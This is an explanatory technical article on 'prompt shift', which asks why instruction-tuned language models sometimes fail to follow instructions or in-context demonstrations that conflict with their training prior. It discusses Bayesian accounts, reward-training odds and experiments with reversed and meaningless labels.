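# Prompt shift: why instructions and examples in a prompt can fail to change what an instruction-tuned language model does

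## What is prompt shift, and how would one know that a prompt had failed to take effect?

Prompt shift occurs when the prompts a language model receives in use, or the behaviour they ask for, differ from the prompts and responses its developers fine-tuned it on. When the difference is large, the model may respond in the way its training made likely and give too little weight to the prompt.

Suppose a user wants a chat model to label reviews in reverse. The user pastes in several reviews, with every favourable one marked "negative" and every hostile one marked "positive", then adds another favourable review with the label left blank. A person who had read the examples would write "negative". The model writes "positive", just as it would have done with no examples. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports experiments of this kind, in which tuned models followed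 reversed labels less readily than the untuned models they came from.

### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a language model only to predict text. The result, called a base model, may continue a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, because the text it learned from contains both. To make the model useful, the developers then collect instructions paired with desired responses and adjust its weights to make each response more probable after its instruction, a process called instruction tuning. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that a model with unlimited flexibility would learn to give the target response a probability of one on every training prompt. The training objective does not determine what such a model does on any other prompt.

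Preference training usually follows. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score new responses. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. A KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far two probability distributions differ), discourages the model's output probabilities from drifting far from those of the starting model. A weaker penalty allows more drift. Direct preference optimisation has the same objective but fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model. All training after the base model is called post-training, and "instruction-tuned model" commonly includes models that also went through preference training.

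During these later stages, the text is formatted with a fixed chat template, which the user never sees. The template's special tokens mark which parts come from the system, the user and the assistant.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the prompt can change. In-context learning is a change in the model's output caused by instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights. A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt, consisting of an input and its output. The query is the new input that the model has to respond to. Guidance means the instructions and demonstrations together.

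A model always has a prior, which is the probability it gives to each possible behaviour before it takes the guidance into account. Part of the prior comes from the ordinary meanings of words, and Lu and colleagues call this part a semantic prior. For example, "positive" goes with praise in most of what people write, so a model is already likely to label a warm review "positive" before it sees any demonstrations. Experimenters can estimate a prior by running the model without the guidance. For the reviews, they would delete the examples, keep the request to classify, and record the answers.

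### Two distributions and what can differ between them

Prompt shift is a difference between two distributions, P and Q. P is the distribution of prompts and desired responses in the fine-tuning data, and Q is the distribution of prompts that arrive in use, each paired with the response its author wants. The two can differ in the surface form of the prompt, in the mix of users and topics, or in the behaviour requested. It is useful to distinguish these differences because a remedy for one may not fix the others.

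Surface form covers wording, layout and notation. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, give the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers" to mean "please reply". In the model's training data, "revert" appeared mostly in code, where it means "undo". The word is common, but it never appeared in training as a request for a reply. Tong and colleagues call an instruction unsupported when its probability in pretraining, given the intended task, was zero. They treat separately the case where the task itself had probability zero, however the user phrases it. Their theory concerns pretraining, but the same distinction between an unfamiliar phrasing and an unfamiliar task can also apply to differences between fine-tuning and use.

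The mix of users and topics can change while each prompt remains ordinary. For example, a model tuned on conversations from last spring may be used this autumn by people who live elsewhere and want help with other things. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) study this kind of shift across months, user groups and locations in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*.

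A prompt can also be mismatched in the behaviour it requests. The words may be familiar, but the request may be for something that fine-tuning made improbable. In a mild example from Dierking and colleagues, an assistant might suggest recipes with animal products when it has no other information, but should stop once it is told that the user is vegan. A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt does not indicate which perspective or behaviour is wanted. A strong default may be appropriate, provided the prompt can override it. The reversed reviews are another example of this mismatch, since their layout is standard and their topic is very common, and only the labelling rule is unusual.

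Statisticians have older names for such differences. If x is the input and y the correct output, covariate shift means that the distribution of x changes while the correct y for a given x stays the same. Concept shift means that the correct y for a given x changes. A new mix of users is covariate shift if the correct response to each prompt stays the same. Most unfamiliar wording is also covariate shift. "Revert" is harder to classify because the correct response to the same sentence may depend on whether a programmer or an office manager wrote it.

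For requested behaviour, the classification depends on what counts as the input, x. If x is the review alone, reversed labels are concept shift, because the same review now has the opposite correct label. If x is the entire prompt, including the demonstrations, the relationship between x and the correct label may be unchanged, and the shift is then covariate shift, because fine-tuning contained few prompts like this one. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) treats the entire prompt as the input in a toy problem where each prompt contains pairs of numbers generated by a linear rule. Training on mostly positive inputs and testing on negative ones counts as covariate shift over prompts. Adding noise to the labels at test time does not, because it changes the best prediction for the same prompt from that of ordinary least squares to that of ridge regression,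 which shrinks its estimates towards zero.

### A term without an agreed meaning

"Prompt shift" has no standard definition. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses the term for the systematic change in a model's output distribution when somebody changes the prompt, for instance by repeating it or adding "Let's think step by step". A large shift in that sense shows that changing the prompt had an effect, whereas a large shift in the sense defined by P and Q suggests that changing the prompt may not have one.

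Related terms are narrower. Seegmiller and Preum's "natural prompt distribution shift" covers only measurable differences between the population of user prompts after deployment and the prompts in the fine-tuning set, and they class it as covariate shift. "Query shift" is narrower still. It means that the query comes from a different distribution than the demonstrations in the same prompt, and it does not involve the training data. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) distinguished this mismatch from the one between the training data and the prompts a model receives later. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classes query shift as covariate shift. It classes "task shift", in which the rule that determines the labels comes from a different family than in training, as concept shift.

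The distinctions have consequences even in a very small model. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analysed a network with a single attention layer, simplified so as to be linear, and trained it on prompts of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ. The vector w is new in each prompt, and the inputs always have the same covariance matrix Λ. When both the training prompts and the test prompt are long, the trained network's prediction for a query x is approximately

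xᵀ Λ⁻¹ (average of yᵢxᵢ over the demonstrations).

Since yᵢ = wᵀxᵢ, that average is roughly Λw if the demonstrations are distributed as they were in training. Λ⁻¹ and Λ cancel, and the prediction is xᵀw, which is correct for nearly any query. Query shift therefore does little harm, given enough demonstrations. If the demonstrations instead have a different covariance Λ′, the prediction becomes xᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w, which is generally wrong. More demonstrations do not help, because Λ⁻¹ is stored in the weights and the prompt cannot change it. Nothing quantitative here carries over to chat models, since this is a simplified network doing numerical regression, and Zhang and colleagues found larger nonlinear transformers more robust. But the example does show, in steps that can all be checked, how a correction fitted to the training prompts can prevent a model from using good demonstrations correctly.

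### Testing whether the guidance took effect

A single output cannot settle whether guidance took effect, because the claim is about what the model would have done otherwise. The test is to hold the query, the layout and everything else fixed, change only the guidance, and see whether the distribution of outputs moves in the direction asked. For a particular response y, query x and guidance g, one can compute

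log p(y | x, g) − log p(y | x).

If the value is positive for the response the guidance asks for, the guidance made that response more likely. Oyama and colleagues compute a similar difference for whole prompts by subtracting a response's log-probability without the prompt from its log-probability with it.

Dierking and colleagues use a strict version of the test. Their questions describe an everyday decision with two possible actions, each expressing one end of a cultural value, such as individualism against collectivism. They instruct the model to answer according to one end, then repeat the question with an instruction to answer according to the other, and compare the probabilities of the two answer labels. For each instruction, they show the options in both orders and average the results, so that a bias towards the first option isn't mistaken for a preference between the actions. A question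 counts as steerable only if the requested answer is the more probable one under both instructions. Both are needed because a model that already leans towards individualism would give the individualist answer even if the instruction had no effect.

This criterion is also demanding because it counts partial effects as failures. If an instruction raises the probability of the requested answer from 2 per cent to 30 per cent, but the other answer remains more likely, the question still counts as a failure. Whether it should depends on how the model is used. The change doesn't help someone who takes only the most likely answer, but it considerably helps someone who draws many samples.

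A model can also fail because the prompt's layout is unfamiliar, rather than because of the behaviour requested. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared tuned models with their base models. They tested each tuned model with the plain prompt written for base models and with two chat-style prompts, and reported the results from whichever prompt worked best.

Accuracy alone cannot show whether demonstrations had any effect. If they carry the usual labels, a model can reach the right answer by following them or by following its prior, and the score is the same. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reports results for an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters classifying film reviews. The model labelled 90.4 per cent correctly without demonstrations and 92.5 per cent with eight correctly labelled ones. It already gave most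 of those correct answers without demonstrations: 89.8 per cent of its answers were unchanged when they were added, and 86.4 per cent were both unchanged and correct. By subtraction, the demonstrations corrected about 6 per cent of the answers and made about 4 per cent wrong.

High agreement with the prior does not prove that the model ignored the demonstrations. A model that took its labelling rule entirely from them would have given mostly the same answers, because the rule and the prior coincide. To distinguish the two cases, the experiment needs demonstrations whose rule conflicts with the prior, such as ones with reversed labels.

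A large gain in accuracy can also mislead, because it does not necessarily mean that the model learned from the labels in the demonstrations. On a task of judging whether two questions are duplicates, the same model scored 40.6 per cent without demonstrations, 78.4 per cent with eight correctly labelled ones, and 71.6 per cent with eight whose labels were reversed. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the labels being right. The demonstrations perhaps helped by making the form of the task clearer, but the reversed labels did not lead the model to reverse its answers.

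### Elicitation and steering

Accuracy is ambiguous because a prompt can do two different jobs. One is what Sorensen and colleagues call capability elicitation, in which the prompt brings out a skill or knowledge the model already has. For example, a few translated sentences show a base model that the user wants a translation, and the model can then safely put nearly all its probability on a correct one. The other job is to steer the model, and in-context steerability is the degree to which information in the prompt can move the model away from its prior to behaviour it would not otherwise show. To write an email in a particular user's style, the model has to give many styles some probability and use samples of that user's writing to choose among them, so a sharp prior, which helps with translation, makes this task harder.

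The distinction between elicitation and steering differs from the one Mao and colleagues draw between skill recognition, in which the prompt selects a pattern learned in pretraining, and skill learning, in which the model picks up a new one from the prompt. A base model was trained on many collectivist arguments, but getting its fine-tuned version to produce one may still take steering if fine-tuning pushed the other way. Papers also differ slightly in how they use the term "steerability". Dierking and colleagues test it with explicit instructions to take a perspective, while Sorensen and colleagues use descriptions and examples of a person's or a process's past outputs. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

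The same reviews can be used to test either elicitation or steering. When the examples have ordinary labels, they match what the model would have done anyway, so success shows only elicitation. Reversing the labels tests steering, because the model then has to act against its prior to succeed. Sorensen and colleagues report that instruction tuning generally preserves the benefit of examples for elicitation but often reduces it for steering. A model can therefore score well on a benchmark of tasks with one familiar right answer even if examples barely change its behavior.

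## Why should a model's training weaken what a prompt tells it?

One explanation treats the prompt as evidence about which task the user wants. Training gives the model a prior over tasks, and the guidance in the prompt makes some tasks more probable and others less. If training made the requested task improbable, the guidance must provide stronger evidence for it, and a few examples may not be enough. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed this account for base models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Extending it to post-training requires another formula and a fairly bold assumption.

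### The prompt as evidence

Xie and colleagues suppose that every pretraining document has a hidden concept that determines how its text develops. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to infer from the earlier sentences what kind of document it is reading. Formally, each concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each step.

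Demonstrations in a prompt can make use of the same ability. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". With a finite set of concepts, the Bayesian formula for such a prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. The posterior, p(concept | prompt), is proportional to p(concept) × p(prompt | concept), which is the prior multiplied by the likelihood of the prompt. Demonstrations work by being more likely under the right concept than under its rivals, until the right concept has nearly all the weight in the sum.

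The difficulty is that prompts are strange documents. A biography goes on from "German" to an occupation, whereas the prompt jumps to "Mahatma Gandhi". The jump is improbable under the right concept, and a rival concept might happen to make it less so. Xie and colleagues proved that the demonstrations can identify the right concept anyway, provided each one carries enough information. Let θ* be the right concept, θ a rival, and k the number of tokens in each demonstration. The condition is that, for every rival,

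KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim.

Each KLⱼ is the average divergence between what the prompt's own distribution and the rival predict for the j-th token of a demonstration. The terms on the right bound the false evidence for the rival that can come from each demonstration's unnatural start and from the separator between demonstrations. If the condition holds, the model's most likely output approaches the most likely output under θ* as the number of demonstrations grows.

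Both sides of the inequality are amounts per demonstration, so adding demonstrations cannot make a failing prompt satisfy it. Longer demonstrations can, because they add terms only to the left side. A failure does limited harm, because a rival that violates the condition makes nearly the same predictions as θ*. Under some further assumptions, the extra error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k.

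The condition omits the prior because any finite head start disappears as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity. Real prompts contain only a handful, and *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) points out that the prior can then dominate the posterior. In *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework*, Chiang and Yogatama (2024) derived a bound for classification that includes the prior probability of the association between label words and meanings, such as "positive" for praise. In the simplest case, the model's total log loss over the demonstrations' labels is at most −log p(association), where p(association) is how probable that association was in the training text.

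If an association has a prior probability of one in ten, the bound guarantees that the correct labels' probabilities over ten demonstrations have a geometric mean of at least 0.79. If the prior probability is one in ten thousand, that minimum drops to 0.40. Using "positive" as the label for hostile reviews is an association of the rarer kind. A model may do better than these minimums.

Xie and colleagues tested their account on artificial text with concepts they controlled. They trained small networks on 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from a mixture of five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of demonstrations, as the theory predicts. In-context learning disappeared when the training text came from a single concept, which leaves nothing to infer. It also disappeared when the text contained every possible transition between tokens at random, so variety alone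 was not enough. Learning also failed on prompts from concepts outside the training mixture. The theory assumes that the right concept is in the mixture, because a concept with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Another result is consistent with the idea that a prompt's form can itself reduce accuracy. In one setting, with twelve concepts and more predictable text, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, and recovered only as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar structure of the prompt was distracting at first.

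### What post-training does to the odds

The effect of post-training is easier to see when comparing only two behaviours, the one the prompt requests and the one training favoured. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the requested behaviour after the prompt equal its prior odds multiplied by one factor for the instruction, one for the query and one for each demonstration. Each factor is the probability of that part of the prompt under the requested behaviour divided by its probability under the favoured one.

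Preference training also multiplies odds. As Dierking and colleagues write the objective, the trained model π should maximise

expected r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π_base is the model before this stage. A larger β means a weaker penalty for leaving the base model. For each prompt, the best possible solution has what physicists call the Gibbs form:

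π*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Now take two responses, y₁ and y₂, and divide one equation by the other. Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x) = [π_base(y₁ | x) / π_base(y₂ | x)] × exp(β × [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded response by the exponential of β times the reward gap. This factor is 2.7 when β times the gap is 1, and 148 when it is 5. A small but consistent preference among raters can therefore become a very strong default when the penalty is weak.

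Suppose the base model assigns equal probability to two behaviours, and β times the gap is 5 in favour of the one the user does not want. The odds of the requested behaviour then fall from 1:1 to 1:148. Suppose also that each demonstration in the prompt doubles those odds.

| Demonstrations | Odds of requested to preferred behaviour | Probability of requested behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 148 | 0.7% |
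| 4 | 1 : 9.3 | 10% |
| 7 | 1 : 1.2 | 46% |
| 8 | 1.7 : 1 | 63% |
| 12 | 28 : 1 | 97% |

Without the reward training, one demonstration would have raised the probability of the requested behaviour to 67 per cent. After that training, four demonstrations raise the probability more than tenfold, but the requested behaviour is still not the most likely answer. A user who looks only at the most likely answer would therefore conclude that the model ignores examples.

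The break-even number of demonstrations is β times the gap, divided by the logarithm of the factor per demonstration. Here that is 5 / 0.69, or about 7.2. Doubling β doubles this number. Weaker demonstrations also raise it. If each one multiplied the odds by 1.2 instead of 2, the user would need 28. An instruction also multiplies the odds, so one that multiplied them by 20 would have the same effect as a little over four of the doubling demonstrations.

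A demonstration helps a model choose between competing behaviours only if those behaviours would produce different answers. Tong and colleagues give the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. Both pairs fit "capital" and "largest city" equally well, so they don't change the odds between the two rules, however often the user repeats them. Pairing Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul resolves the ambiguity because those pairs fit only "largest city". In a related test, Tong and colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to name the sport associated with a country. Accuracy was 60 per cent with eight demonstrations that pointed clearly to one rule, but 20 per cent with eight ambiguous ones.

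The worked example is idealised because it treats the Gibbs formula, which describes responses to a given prompt, as if it described a prior over tasks. We can get the same numbers without mentioning tasks by taking the base model's odds after N demonstrations to be 2ᴺ and multiplying by the reward factor at the end. But this requires the reward gap to stay the same whatever demonstrations the prompt contains. If raters rewarded responses for following the examples, the gap would shrink or change sign as soon as examples appeared, and training would make the prompt more effective. The formula also describes the optimum on the training prompts, which real training only approximates.

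A second assumption, that post-training doesn't change the factor by which each demonstration multiplies the odds, may be false. Training could make the model worse at telling which behaviour a demonstration exemplifies, so that each one multiplies the odds by 1.1 where it used to double them. The difference matters to a user because a shifted prior is a fixed obstacle that enough good demonstrations will overcome, whereas weaker evidence makes every further demonstration less useful. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, models that stopped following an instruction had mostly also stopped recognising the answer that matched it, which suggests that a shifted prior is at most part of the explanation.

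Post-training can also make a prompt more effective. Chiang and Yogatama observe that instruction-tuning data contains many documents in which a label always follows an input in a fixed format. Training on such data makes prompts in that format less unusual for the model, which tightens their bound and should let demonstrations take effect sooner. The same tuning may therefore speed up learning from prompts in familiar formats while making particular behaviours less likely to begin with.

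Those odds stay finite under the penalised objective, because the Gibbs formula multiplies the base model's probabilities by an exponential, which is never zero. Any behaviour the base model could produce therefore remains possible in principle. Supervised instruction tuning in its basic form has no such penalty, so its objective puts no limit on the odds.

### Instructions that never went with the task

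The instruction itself can also cause problems. Tong and colleagues call an instruction unsupported if pretraining never paired it with the intended task, as when "revert" is used to mean "reply". If Bayes' rule is taken literally, such an instruction has probability zero under the intended task, so the task's posterior probability is also zero, whatever demonstrations the prompt includes.

Real models, however, compute a finite score for any text they receive. Tong and colleagues build that into the theory. They take a familiar instruction for the same task as an anchor, draw a straight line from it to the unsupported instruction in the space of numerical representations the model uses for words, and extend the anchor's log-odds smoothly along the line. The unsupported instruction then receives a finite penalty instead of an infinite one.

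When one unsupported instruction governs the whole prompt, they prove that, for a sufficiently large number N of demonstrations,

| model's probability − correct probability | ≤ C × exp(−αN) + ε.

C includes the penalty from the instruction, and α is the rate at which demonstrations distinguish the intended task from its closest rival. The odd wording makes C larger but leaves α the same as for a supported instruction. The smooth extension along the line is needed only to limit the size of the penalty. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed, finite penalty would be enough for the main conclusion, since evidence that grows with every demonstration must eventually exceed a constant.

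In this theory, copying the odd instruction into every demonstration changes nothing, because the user chose the wording once and the copies count as one observation. But when each demonstration has its own odd instruction, as when a retrieval system pools records from several companies with private labels, each new demonstration adds a penalty as well as evidence. The prediction then converges only if the evidence grows faster than the total penalty.

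In the worked example, each demonstration doubles the odds, so eight demonstrations are enough to offset a fixed 148-fold reduction. If each demonstration also carries a strange label that divides the odds by 1.5, it multiplies the odds by only 1.33 overall, and the user needs 18 demonstrations. If each label divides the odds by 2 or more, no number of demonstrations is enough.

Tong and colleagues tested the contrast on three-digit addition with Qwen3-235B. Every prompt had the same query, whose answer was 1345, and from 1 to 50 demonstrations with correct sums. In one condition, the operator symbol in the demonstrations was always +. In another it was always ×, which is wrong but consistent. In the third, they chose ×, / or − separately for each demonstration.

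The researchers recorded the log-probability of each correct digit and how much it changed as they added demonstrations. With +, it hardly changed. With a constant ×, it changed a lot at first, then settled as the model's confidence in the correct digits recovered. With mixed symbols, confidence stayed low and unstable, and large jumps continued even with many demonstrations. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model in the same family, showed the same pattern with larger swings.

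This agrees with the theory, but the test is narrow. It uses one query and reports log-probabilities, so it does not show how often the model would answer correctly. Nobody outside the developer can check whether pretraining ever paired × with sums, and Tong and colleagues claim only to have compared consistent mismatch with varying mismatch. A changing symbol also looks more informative than a constant one, and the model may have treated the changes as meaningful. The main text describes the model as pretrained, but the figure captions label it "Instruct". Either way, the experiment does not compare a tuned model with its base, so it cannot show what post-training contributed.

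The theorems assume that the set of tasks is finite, that the intended task had positive probability in pretraining, and that the demonstrations are independent draws from that task and on average favour it over every rival. If the demonstrations share an instruction, its wording must be chosen once, and the demonstrations must not depend on it. The most consequential assumption concerns ε, which measures how far the actual model departs from the ideal Bayesian predictor, and the proof does not show that ε is small.

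Tong and colleagues measured a version of this gap directly by training small transformers on three modular arithmetic tasks and then moving the instruction away from familiar ones. They measured the gap as the largest difference between the model's and the ideal predictor's probabilities for any output. When the distance was a quarter of the usual separation between familiar instructions, the gap was about 0.10 with 64 demonstrations. At four times the usual separation, it was 0.53 with one demonstration and 0.56 with 64. So with very unfamiliar instructions, the model no longer behaved like the ideal predictor, and more demonstrations did not help. This is arguably the more important finding for prompt shift, though it comes from toy models.

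A task that pretraining never contained is harder still, because its prior is zero and demonstrations of the whole task should not help. They did not help in another small experiment, in which Tong and colleagues trained networks to add 1, to double and to subtract 3, all modulo 17, then asked for the combination 2x − 1. The error rate stayed near 96 per cent whether the prompt held one demonstration or 64. When the prompt broke the same calculation into the three familiar steps, the error rate fell from 46 per cent to under 1 per cent as the number of demonstrations rose from one to 64. When the three steps included unfamiliar operations, it stayed between 87 and 90 per cent.

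### Where models depart from the account

If demonstrations are independent given the task, their factors multiply, and the product is the same in any order. But when Xie and colleagues reordered the same four demonstrations in their artificial-text experiments, the language models' accuracy changed by 10 to 40 per cent, much as other researchers had found for GPT-3. Unlike the simple product in the worked example, the hidden Markov model used by Xie and colleagues allows order to have some effect, because it treats each demonstration as a continuation of the one before.

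*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* shows more precisely what changes with the order of demonstrations. Its main example is GPT2-XL, an old base model with 1.5 billion parameters, which classified film reviews after seeing four demonstrations in various orders and mixtures of labels. The F1 score, a measure of how often the final labels were right, varied widely and on average barely reached 0.8. But in most configurations, the model ranked a random favourable review as more positive than a random hostile one more than 95 per cent of the time. Order and label balance mainly changed how inclined the model was overall to answer "positive".

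Much of the Bayesian description still holds under that pattern. The output behaves like an overall inclination combined with sound evidence from the query. But training alone doesn't determine the inclination, because the arrangement of the prompt shifts it too. The count of "eight demonstrations" in the worked example is therefore better read as an average over arrangements, with a wide spread.

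Models that fit the same artificial text almost equally well can differ in how well they learn from prompts. On one version of the data, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM (an older recurrent design) had losses of 1.33 and 1.35 on held-out text, but their accuracies with 64 demonstrations were 81 and 96 per cent. If models simply reproduced the Bayesian prediction for their training distribution, two models that fit the text equally well would learn equally well from prompts. Architecture clearly matters too, and the theory cannot capture its effect because it concerns only the distribution of the text.

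Models depart most sharply from the examples in a prompt when those examples fall outside the training range. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch to predict a polynomial's value from examples of its inputs and outputs. The examples had no noise, so a few of them determined the polynomial exactly. During training, all inputs and coefficients lay between −1 and 1. For straight lines, the mean squared error in that range was about 0.00001. It rose to 0.04 when the coefficients came from a range twice as wide, 0.62 at three times and 27 at ten times. Ordinary least squares, given the same examples, was exact at every range. The transformer's error also grew sharply relative to the size of the target values, so larger numbers alone do not explain the increase.

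The result is a serious objection to the view that transformers learn a general procedure, such as least squares, and run it on whatever the prompt contains. It is less of an objection to the Bayesian account, because a coefficient of 5 had zero probability in training. An ideal Bayesian with that prior would also fail, for the same reason that the networks of Xie and colleagues failed on unseen concepts.

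Shifts in the inputs are harder to explain in Bayesian terms. If the function is an ordinary one and only the query lies outside the training range, a Bayesian who had identified the function from the examples would apply it. Instead, the transformers' predictions levelled off at fixed values as inputs grew, regardless of the examples. Naim and colleagues attribute part of this to the final normalisation layer, which rescales the network's last internal representation and so bounds its output. But a network they trained without that layer did no better at large coefficients, with an error of 36 at ten times the range.

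Naim and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which the query draws on the examples. Attention gives each position in the prompt a weight, and the weights sum to one. The effective context size is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of positions when all the weights are equal, and one when a single position has all the weight. As they moved the query away from the training range, the average effective context size in the first layer fell, reaching about 1.8 at nine times the range. The query was then drawing on roughly two positions at that layer, although all the examples were still in the prompt.

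Concentrated attention accompanies the failure and may contribute to it, but removing the concentration did not fix the failure. Flattening the attention weights after training did not restore accuracy and made it worse under large shifts. New networks trained with flatter attention, or with other attention rules, broke down in the same way.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to chat models. Naim and colleagues used fairly small networks and synthetic functions, and a bound on numerical output has little bearing on a choice between the words "positive" and "negative". Narrowed attention could matter for language, but testing that would mean measuring how much weight a tuned model gives to the user's text inside a chat template, which polynomial regression cannot do. More generally, as Tong and colleagues note in their own derivation, training fixes any model's predictions only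 for prompts that could have occurred in training. Bayes' rule may describe the predictions for those prompts well and still be a poor guide to a prompt far outside them, where the model's output depends on its architecture and on chance effects in optimisation.

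## Do tuned models follow examples that contradict what the words usually mean?

Tuned models tend to follow such examples less than their base models do. But the gap depends on the model and the dataset, and some tuned models follow the examples on most items. Wei and colleagues tested this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) by reversing the labels in a prompt.

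### Reversed labels

Wei and colleagues tested three families of OpenAI models (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex), Google's PaLM, and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The reversed-label test used six tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, classifying the sentiment of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, detecting hate speech, identifying duplicate questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts for the last task were too long for PaLM. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, 32 in all, and each dataset had 100 test items.

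The researchers reversed a growing share of the demonstrations' labels, from none to all, but still scored the answers against the ordinary labels. Suppose a model classifies 80 per cent of items correctly when the demonstrations have ordinary labels. Its accuracy will stay at 80 per cent if it ignores the reversal and fall to 20 per cent if it follows the reversal perfectly. Accuracy clearly below 50 per cent therefore means the model mostly followed the demonstrations. A score near 50 per cent is ambiguous, because the model may be guessing, or it may follow the demonstrations on half the items and its prior on the rest.

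With every label reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent. If it had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have been 9.7 per cent. The accuracy of small models hardly changed. Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to follow reversed labels emerges with scale. But they had to class the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, as "small" because its accuracy never fell below chance, so something other than the number of parameters must matter too.

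Comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM isolates the effect of tuning. PaLM's average accuracy went as low as 31 per cent, while no Flan-PaLM model scored below random guessing, even at 540 billion parameters. On every dataset, each Flan-PaLM model followed the reversed labels less often than the PaLM model of the same size. With 100 items per dataset, the sampling error on these averages is only about two percentage points, which is too small to explain the gap.

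Instruction tuning may not always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 is also instruction-tuned. Wei and colleagues did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not tell whether the two families shared the same base models. The cause may be Flan-PaLM's training data, a collection of language tasks whose labels had their ordinary meanings. Some of these tasks included demonstrations in the prompt, but following them gave the same answer as following the usual meaning of the labels, so training never rewarded the model for preferring the demonstrations. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training on arbitrary labels instead restored the ability to follow reversed ones.

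One dataset didn't fit the pattern of scale: even small models followed the reversed labels when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones. Wei and colleagues could not say why. Perhaps the prior is weaker for this task, since people seldom write "subjective" next to a subjective sentence.

### Meaningless labels

In a companion test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with words unrelated to the task, such as "foo" for a negative review and "bar" for a positive one. The usual meanings of these labels neither help nor mislead the model, so it can learn the mapping only from the demonstrations.

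Tuning helped here, with Flan-PaLM-8B scoring 9.6 points higher than PaLM-8B on average and nearly matching PaLM-62B. It led PaLM-8B by 28 points on film reviews but trailed it by 23 on classifying sentences as subjective or objective. With only one example per class, Flan-PaLM scored close to zero on most datasets, possibly because it answered with something other than the labels "foo" or "bar".

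A model can do well with meaningless labels and badly with reversed ones. On film reviews, the InstructGPT model text-curie-001 did up to 74 points better at learning meaningless labels than at following reversed ones. It could evidently learn a mapping from the demonstrations, but not one that reversed the usual meanings of familiar words.

The two PaLM results are consistent if tuning made each demonstration more informative but strengthened the prior on familiar labels even more. The invented numbers below show how this could work. As in the earlier worked example, each demonstration multiplies the odds of the demonstrated rule by a constant factor.

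| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds of the reversed rule | 1 : 1,000 | 1 : 100,000 |
| Factor per demonstration | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Probability of the reversed rule after 32 demonstrations | 82% | 32% |
| Probability of the right "foo/bar" rule after 4 demonstrations, from even odds | 74% | 79% |

The tuned model learns more from each demonstration, so it does better when the labels are meaningless. But when the labels are reversed, it starts so far behind that 32 demonstrations are not enough for it to catch up.

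Success with "foo" and "bar" doesn't mean that a model can learn any mapping. When Wei and colleagues also replaced every word of the inputs with other words, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost all the datasets. The models had probably recognised a distinction they already knew, such as praise against complaint, and attached new names to it. Models can sometimes learn a new distinction too. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) asked LLaMA-2 models which of two people had written a private message. The messages came from two of the paper's authors and could not have been in the training data, yet the models did significantly better than chance.

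*The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that both base and instruction-tuned models performed worse with generic labels than with meaningful ones. This is compatible with Flan-PaLM outperforming PaLM when both are given the same meaningless labels.

### What random labels showed

In an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance dropped only slightly. This seemed to suggest that the labels hardly matter. They argued that models learn the set of possible labels, the format and the kind of input from demonstrations, but not which input goes with which label.

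Random labels are a weaker test than reversed ones because they contain no rule for the model to follow. A model that learns from random labels should become less certain, but its accuracy won't fall as long as the right label remains the most probable. The finding therefore shows that the models Min and colleagues tested could often do without correct labels, but not that a model would ignore consistently reversed ones.

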